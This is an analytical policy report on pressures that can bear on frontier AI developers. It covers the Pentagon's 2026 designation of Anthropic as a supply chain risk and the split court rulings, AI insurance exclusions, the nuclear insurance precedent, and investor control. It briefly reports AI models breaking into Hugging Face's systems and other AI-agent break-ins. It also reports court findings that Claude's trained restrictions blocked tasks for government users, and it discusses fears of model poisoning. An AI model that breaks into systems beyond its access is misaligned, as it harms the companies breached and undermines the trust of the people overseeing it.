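American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year, which was less than 2% of the company's revenue at the time. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours. The department's own spending therefore gave it little power over the company.

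The department's contract terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

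The department had serious reasons to object. Armed forces need to know that their tools will work in an emergency, and elected governments usually decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company for an exception in real time. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but even with a well-meaning supplier, it is a problem for a commander to be unsure whether the supplier will object.

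Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a finding that its products endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

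Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

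### What contractors could still do

Hegseth's post went much further than the formal letters that followed. Read literally, it would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Mayer Brown explained that the letters covered only defence procurement, so contractors could keep doing business with Anthropic and use Claude in their other work.

| Measure | What it restricted | Result in court |
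|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use by any federal agency | Unlawful for most agencies to carry out |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Use in national security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Use in a wider range of the department's information technology contracts | Lawful, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

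Under FASCSA, contractors pass a standard clause to all their subcontractors, so it reaches every company in the supply chain. Each company must check a federal database for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect it, the company must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it has used a banned product on the contract. It then has three business days to report any such use and ten to report how it plans to fix the problem. Contractors can request waivers. A safety regulator with this kind of clause would not need to find every user of a model itself.

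The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business with Anthropic, but he never withdrew the post. Judge Rita Lin of the district court called the ban a "secondary boycott". She noted that the department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly giving future contracts to others. A cautious contractor therefore had a reason to drop Claude altogether, whatever the formal letters allowed.

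### Lost business and later revenue

Anthropic sued in March and gave the courts sworn estimates of the damage. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from defence work alone. He also estimated that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. He thought the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions.

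Business customers reacted within days, and more than 100 contacted Anthropic to express doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Department of War. A financial services company paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Trade associations told the court that their members were facing terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

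This evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and its supporters. The company was asking for an urgent court order, so it had reason to emphasise the worst case. And customers who express doubt may well stay. But the executives gave their estimates under oath, and the government did not rebut them. The Food and Drug Administration also went beyond what the formal letters required when it switched.

The securities filing that Fortune reported in November implies that Anthropic's revenue then grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If "multiple billions" meant a loss of $3 billion, that would have been about 9% of the nine-month total of more than $33 billion.

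The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin replied that revenue after 26 March proved little, because on that date she had temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under § 3252. She was right about the broad boycott, which had lasted less than four weeks.

The FASCSA designation, by contrast, stayed in force after the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under that statute, refused on 8 April to suspend it. According to MeriTalk, the designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The judges described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, and Anthropic's later revenue is consistent with that. Anthropic might have earned more without the designation, but a fast-growing developer could evidently survive losing defence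 work. It is unclear whether it could survive a boycott by every company that sells to the military.

### The split in the courts

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this definition as applying to covert attacks, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

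She also found little evidence of danger. The department had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides when to use it.

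The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He based it partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

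In her temporary order in March, Lin had written that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called the order "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin found that Michael had not given this reason in his assessment, and that existing rules seemed to cover subcontractors.

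In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic deliberately trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

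FASCSA is worded more broadly than § 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as a word that can mean controlling something skilfully, with no bad motive. The majority therefore asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

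The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The majority said the president and the secretary of war must balance "the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

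Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She argued that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a supply chain risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

The statutes' different wording explains part of the split, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, although Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which contained much more hostile language. The majority is right that a well-meant restriction can make a military system fail. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". But Henderson's objection is strong. Software licences often restrict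 how customers may use a product, so the majority's reading could let the department turn an ordinary contract dispute into a national security finding.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate terms. The dispute is over what else the department may do when a supplier refuses those terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.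 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

### What the pressure achieved

The department did not get what it wanted from Anthropic. The company had given up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, but it went to court rather than give up the last two. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". For such a company, the cost of compliance (C in the earlier model) includes more than money, so even a threat worth billions of dollars may not be enough to make it comply.

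The department also gave Anthropic no clear way to get the sanctions lifted. Hegseth said "This decision is final," and the designation had no end date. In court, the government said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the department's terms. If so, the company had little to gain by giving in. Michael kept negotiating, which suggests a deal might still have been possible, but Anthropic could not count on one.

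The pressure affected other companies much more. Some contractors began looking for alternatives before any court had ruled. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (see Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*), even though the designation covers only defence procurement. A contractor can usually replace Claude more easily than it can replace the Pentagon as a customer.

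California could not easily copy this. Its attorney general has no comparable budget or national security powers, and few companies depend on the state as heavily as defence contractors depend on the Pentagon. But California buys AI services, and it could refuse to buy from a developer that has not corrected a violation of the state's frontier law. It could also require its contractors not to buy from that developer for state work. Officials who threaten business relationships unrelated to state purchasing face constitutional limits, especially when they want to suppress speech.

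Governments can use the same clauses to demand more safety or less. In this case the government wanted to remove two limits that the developer wanted to keep. Other developers will have noticed that publicly defending such limits can harm a developer. A state that encourages buyers to enforce safety rules should therefore expect a larger buyer to demand less safety.

### Ordinary buyers

Private companies have started to ask for safety certificates, but mostly general ones. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of sensitive AI systems for ISO 42001 certification, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025. Auditors for this standard check how a company manages AI but do not certify that a particular model is safe, so the certificate is only modest evidence about catastrophic risks.

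Companies have acted quickly when their own data seemed to be in danger. Within days of DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, hundreds of companies tried to block it. The cybersecurity company Armis told Bloomberg that about 70% of its customers had asked for blocks. The companies were mainly worried that data would leak to the Chinese government. Microsoft banned its employees from using the DeepSeek app but offered the company's open-weight model on its own cloud, where DeepSeek would not receive the data. A company gains directly from protecting its secrets, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

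A safety incident's effect on government sales can be brief. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler. Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then dropped xAI from a planned deal. But the Department of War gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts. The GSA signed its own agreement with xAI in September, for 42 cents per agency, so its reluctance delayed the sale by a couple of months at most.

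Large companies do not seem to have left frontier developers in great numbers over safety in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter despite the summer's break-ins by AI agents. This is weak evidence, because many customers would not have had time to move, and some may have demanded changes in private. A better test would be to survey companies on which safety terms they require, whether they check compliance and whether they have ever ended a contract over a violation.

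The spread of Chinese open-weight models suggests that price and performance matter more to many buyers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, the companies chose them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. American government tests found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, but these matter less to a company that uses a model only to sort its own support tickets.

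The chairs call the trend a security risk and recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, which would make switching easier. Congress took a similar approach in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even if the companies use it only outside their government work. Congress can therefore impose a much wider ban than Hegseth could announce on his own.

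A ban would probably protect federal systems better than it would influence Chinese developers. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may pay the developer nothing, so the developer loses no revenue when the company stops. Contractors would also have to find out which models their suppliers use, since a programmer may not know which model a coding tool runs on. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, buyers have the most power before they build a model into their products, so a regulator that wants their help should ask before then.

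## Insurers

Companies buy liability insurance to pay for harm they cause to others. An insurer that covers an AI developer loses money when the developer causes an accident, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless developers more, require precautions or refuse coverage. But many insurers have responded to AI by seeking permission to exclude it from their policies, which does little to make developers safer.

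### How an insurer puts pressure on a firm

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than governments. A shorter version published by the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation*, describes the tools insurers use.

An insurer first asks the applicant to fill out a long form about its operations, and may check some answers, for example by surveying a site. If the insurer finds an important falsehood in the form when the firm later makes a claim, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This gives applicants a reason to be honest even though the insurer cannot verify everything.

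The insurer then sets a price, charging less to firms that take precautions. It can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers, for example, now generally require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

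Once the policy begins, the insurer benefits from preventing accidents, so it may inspect the firm. Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills, and cyber insurers continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses.

An insurer that still doesn't want to cover a risk can exclude it from the policy or refuse to insure the firm. An exclusion leaves the firm to pay for the harm, and the insurer has no reason to help prevent harm it won't pay for.

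An insurer could ask an AI developer for its safety tests, charge less if an independent auditor confirms them, and require prompt reports of serious incidents. If the developer hid an incident, the insurer could decline to renew the policy. Commercial policies usually last a year, so non-renewal would often be a slower sanction than a cloud cutoff.

### When a firm needs insurance

A refusal matters only if the firm needs cover. The law sometimes requires it, as it does for drivers in most American states. Business customers can require it too, and Trout says general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large companies. Lenders often insist on it as well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover, and major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required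 terrorism cover. A small firm may also need insurance because one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

In 2012 the United States and its European allies used this dependence against Iran by cutting off most tankers carrying its crude oil from insurance against spills and collisions. Nearly all major oil ports refuse ships without this insurance, so Iran's exports plummeted, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

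Large AI developers depend less on insurers because they can pay many claims themselves or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive is unlikely to refuse its parent coverage. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some online risks since the 2010s, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them.

### Whether insurers make firms safer

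Ben-Shahar and Logue base their case on information and competition. An insurer sees accidents at many firms, so it can learn which precautions work, and it can win customers by passing on the savings. It may also pay for precautions that no single customer would. A hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing other cars too, because they cannot tell which cars have one. The owner gets only part of this benefit, while an insurer that covers many cars gets much more. Insurers have often given owners 20% discounts for installing a tracker.

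The history of workplace accidents provides some support for using insurers to improve safety. American states made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout writes that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably helped, but machinery and working practices were changing anyway.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this case is too optimistic. Insurance makes firms less careful because someone else will pay for accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers' precautions mostly limit the carelessness that insurance causes. A firm with insurance and regular inspections may therefore be no safer than the same firm with neither. Insurers may also charge too little to win customers, or help firms avoid liability without making them safer.

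The record of cyber insurance supports the critics. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers arguably helped finance the criminals. Trout adds that some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may save the insurer money, but it makes the problem harder for the company to fix.

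Trout's earlier article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), tries to identify when each side is right. He argues that insurance can reduce harm if firms would take too little care without it and insurers have better incentives. He thinks frontier AI meets the first condition, at least for catastrophes. Developers are racing for market share, their competitors benefit from much of their safety research, and young companies tend to underestimate rare disasters. He sees much less potential for insurance to prevent small, frequent product failures, because customers and courts already punish those.

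Trout did this research before he joined AIUC, but his employer would still gain if more developers bought insurance. His argument also doesn't show that insurers would enforce AI rules well. They would need to be able to judge how safe a developer is and have enough money at stake to care.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers have few past AI losses on which to base prices, and those losses vary enormously. CSIS lists both Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and an award of 812 Canadian dollars over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, partly because customers know far more about their own use of AI than insurers do.

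Trout replies that no new risk has a record of past losses, and that experts can test an AI model much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. He worries more that models change quickly, so last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's. Insurers also need access to a model to test it. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded in June 2026 that the market cannot evaluate frontier models because of restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos.

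AI failures can also affect many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million and has only about a 0.2% chance of paying more than $200 million. If every customer uses the same model and all the claims come from a single defect, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money to cover a bad year.

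Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurer. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so a pandemic started with an AI model's help could cost about 15 times that surplus. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters that AI safety laws aim to prevent.

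### Damage above the policy limit

Every policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the premium for a single possible disaster is

premium = chance of the disaster × the damage or the policy limit, whichever is smaller

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with $50 billion in damage, and its insurance covers up to $300 million. The premium is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million. The expected damage is $500 million a year, about 167 times as much.

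Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of the disaster but cost $20 million a year. The table shows what it would save on average each year if courts held the developer liable for all the damage.

| Who saves money | Most they could lose in the disaster | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $300 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer with $1 billion in assets | $1 billion | $5 million |
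| Developer with $30 billion in assets | $30 billion | $150 million |
| Everyone, including uncompensated victims | $50 billion | $250 million |

The insurer would reduce the premium by at most $1.5 million, far too little to pay for the safety measure. The developer with $30 billion in assets should still buy the measure to protect its own money. The developer with $1 billion would save only $6.5 million, including the lower premium, so it has no financial reason to buy the measure, even though it is well worth the cost for society as a whole.

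If the policy's limit were $20 billion, the measure would save the insurer $100 million a year on average, so the insurer could require it and still offer a cheaper policy. A limit this large might also influence a rich but overconfident developer. If its founders think the chance of a disaster is one in a million, a premium of $200 million a year would force them to take a more cautious estimate seriously.

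### Exclusions and new policies

Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default, but insurers are preparing to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, effective 1 January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

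The proposed exclusions can be very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley asked to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such wording, an insurer might refuse a claim just because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

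An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG, for example, got approval but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. The number of approvals therefore overstates how much cover firms have already lost, though many could lose cover when they renew their policies.

The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyber policies that define a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover such an attack.

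Other insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI:

| Insurer | What it offers | How it checks or limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if a model performs worse than agreed | Agrees a measure of accuracy or errors in advance |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for failures such as false answers | Limits the amount |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million per customer | Audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
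| AXA XL | Cover for data poisoning and some legal violations | Excludes firms that only use other companies' models |

CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance before they offer cover. These insurers are closer to what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind. But a company that both writes a safety standard and sells insurance based on it may be tempted to make the standard easy to meet. The cover available is also small for a frontier developer. Even AIUC's maximum of $50 million is less than seven hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

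### What the largest developers can buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although Semafor noted that the amount was disputed. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported maximum insurance coverage. Anthropic's insurance did not pay for the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). EconoFact says it is unclear how much the company paid directly. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims.

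When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so this does not mean Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but it does fit what Kalinich said about the market.

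CSIS argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a small clinic considering an AI diagnosis tool, but it is clearly not true of Anthropic, which has grown rapidly without full insurance. When insurers exclude AI risks from a frontier developer's coverage, they stop monitoring those risks but do not stop the developer's work.

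Exclusions may put more pressure on a developer's customers than on the developer. Outside copyright claims, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Customers may therefore have to pay for most of the harm from a bad model. An insurer could offer a hospital cheaper cover for choosing a model that has passed an independent audit. If enough hospitals took the offer, developers would have a reason to get their models audited. But an insurer that excludes AI completely can't offer this discount.

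### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power shows how a law can change what insurers will cover. American insurers would not cover the first commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors must now carry about $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits liability to that amount. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage.

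The duty to contribute gives each operator a direct financial interest in every other operator's safety. The liability limit weakens that interest, because operators do not pay for damage above it. The law therefore leaves the same kind of gap as a policy limit, though at a much higher amount.

Two specialist insurers serve the US nuclear power industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers liability to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accident damage, so an operator that lost its cover could lose permission to run its reactor.

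NEIL can also draw on the work of INPO, the industry body whose president asked Peach Bottom's owner to share his critical letter with its nuclear insurer. INPO's ratings reportedly affect the premiums operators pay NEIL. If so, a poor rating embarrasses an operator and also costs it money, and NEIL benefits from the judgment of inspectors who know the plants well.

Nuclear insurers also priced a new risk with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers were much closer. He also credits them with part of the large fall in serious incidents since then. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed because the federal regulator (the NRC) and INPO were working on the same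 plants.

Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions:

| | Nuclear power in the United States | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No general requirement |
| Who pays the public after a major accident | Operators, usually without proof of fault | Often depends on who a court finds at fault |
| Limit on liability | About $16 billion per accident | No comparable federal limit |
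| Industry insurers | American Nuclear Insurers and NEIL | None |
| Expert ratings for insurers | INPO's | No comparable ratings of every developer |
| Regulator that can stop operations | NRC | No comparable licensing agency |

CSIS also points out that an accident at one of the roughly one hundred commercial reactors in the United States happens in a known place, while a defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses across many industries. This is a strong argument against copying nuclear insurance for every business that uses AI, but a weaker one against a scheme limited to the few companies that build frontier models, since a regulator could easily identify them.

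### Mandatory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Under such a mandate, an insurer's refusal to provide coverage would matter even to a rich developer.

If lawmakers required every AI company to carry a small policy, insurers would compete mainly on price, and a frontier developer could buy the cheapest policy without changing its practices. Trout prefers a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers, bars them from using captive insurers that cover only their parent company, and encourages them to form a mutual insurer.

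In a mutual, developers would insure each other. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion, so each would have a strong reason to check the others' safety. Their engineers would also understand the risks better than an ordinary insurer's staff. But the members would be competitors, with reasons to protect their secrets and possibly to agree on lenient rules. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not from the ban on boycotts, so Trout says a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need clear safety criteria before it used exclusion, its most severe sanction.

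If developers would not form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could require them to carry insurance and more or less force insurers to provide it through a shared company. This would stop insurers from withdrawing, but they would probably charge more and have a worse relationship with developers.

A mandate without such a guarantee could amount to a ban. If the law required $20 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, developers would have to stop work. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should make that decision openly rather than leave it to insurers. A government can avoid the problem by requiring only as much cover as insurers will sell, but that amount might be too low to give them much reason to prevent a catastrophe.

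CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to those for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers would pay for losses up to a set amount, and the government would pay the rest. This could persuade more insurers to offer cover, but they would have little reason to worry about damage above that amount. The government could charge developers for the risk it takes on, with lower fees for safer developers, but it would then need to judge their safety itself.

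Weak regulators could also take the smaller step of publishing what they find. If an attorney general published a finding that a developer had hidden a serious incident, insurers would learn something they might struggle to discover themselves, and could ask about it before renewing the developer's policy.

State insurance commissioners have more direct power because insurers need their approval to change many standard policies. A commissioner with the legal authority could refuse to approve an AI exclusion unless the insurer offers to restore the cover for firms that pass a safety audit. This would work better on ordinary businesses than on frontier developers, because large companies can often buy specialist policies that do not need a commissioner's approval.

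## Investors and lenders

A large AI developer can operate without full insurance, but it cannot keep expanding without money for computing. Much of that money comes from investors and lenders, who can put pressure on a developer in several ways:

| Channel | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | Investment funds, banks and corporate partners | Others may supply the money |
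| Selling shares | Any shareholder, though private companies often restrict sales | Someone else buys the shares |
| Voting on proposals | Holders of voting shares | Founders often control most of the votes |
| Choosing directors | At OpenAI, a foundation; at Anthropic, a trust and the founders | Outside investors have little say |
| Loan conditions | Banks and bondholders | Lenders care mostly about repayment |
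| Suing over misleading statements | Investors who lost money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | They must prove that a statement was misleading |

### Who controls the developers

Outside shareholders rarely have enough votes to force a leading developer to change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, describes a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders can therefore defeat a shareholder proposal on these matters even if everyone else supports it. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

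The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and would lose no money by insisting on an expensive safety measure, so a regulator might do better to approach them than to approach a pension fund. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

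At OpenAI, only the nonprofit foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. The foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025. If every share had one vote and the foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. The foundation would then choose the replacement.

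Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. xAI is part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. An investor who sells its shares because it objects to how one of these companies develops AI also gives up its stake in the company's search engine, social networks or rockets.

### Why selling shares has little effect

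When an investor sells shares, the company loses no money, because another investor buys them. The sale can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price, since the company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Economists call this a higher cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for their money.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, show that the increase depends mainly on how much money avoids the targeted companies, how many companies it avoids and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. A simplified version of this reasoning gives

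extra return ≈ m × d × s ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − r²)

Here m is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, d is the targeted companies' fraction of the stock market, s is the fraction of money held by investors who avoid those companies, and r is the correlation between the targeted shares and the others. If r is close to 1, the two groups of shares are close substitutes, so the remaining investors need only a small discount to hold more of the targeted ones.

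The table assumes that m is 6%, d is 25% and r is 0.93. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Share of money that avoids the companies | Increase in the cost of capital | Extra yearly cost on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | $4 million |
| 20% | 5 basis points | $51 million |
| 50% | 20 basis points | $203 million |
| 80% | 81 basis points | $811 million |

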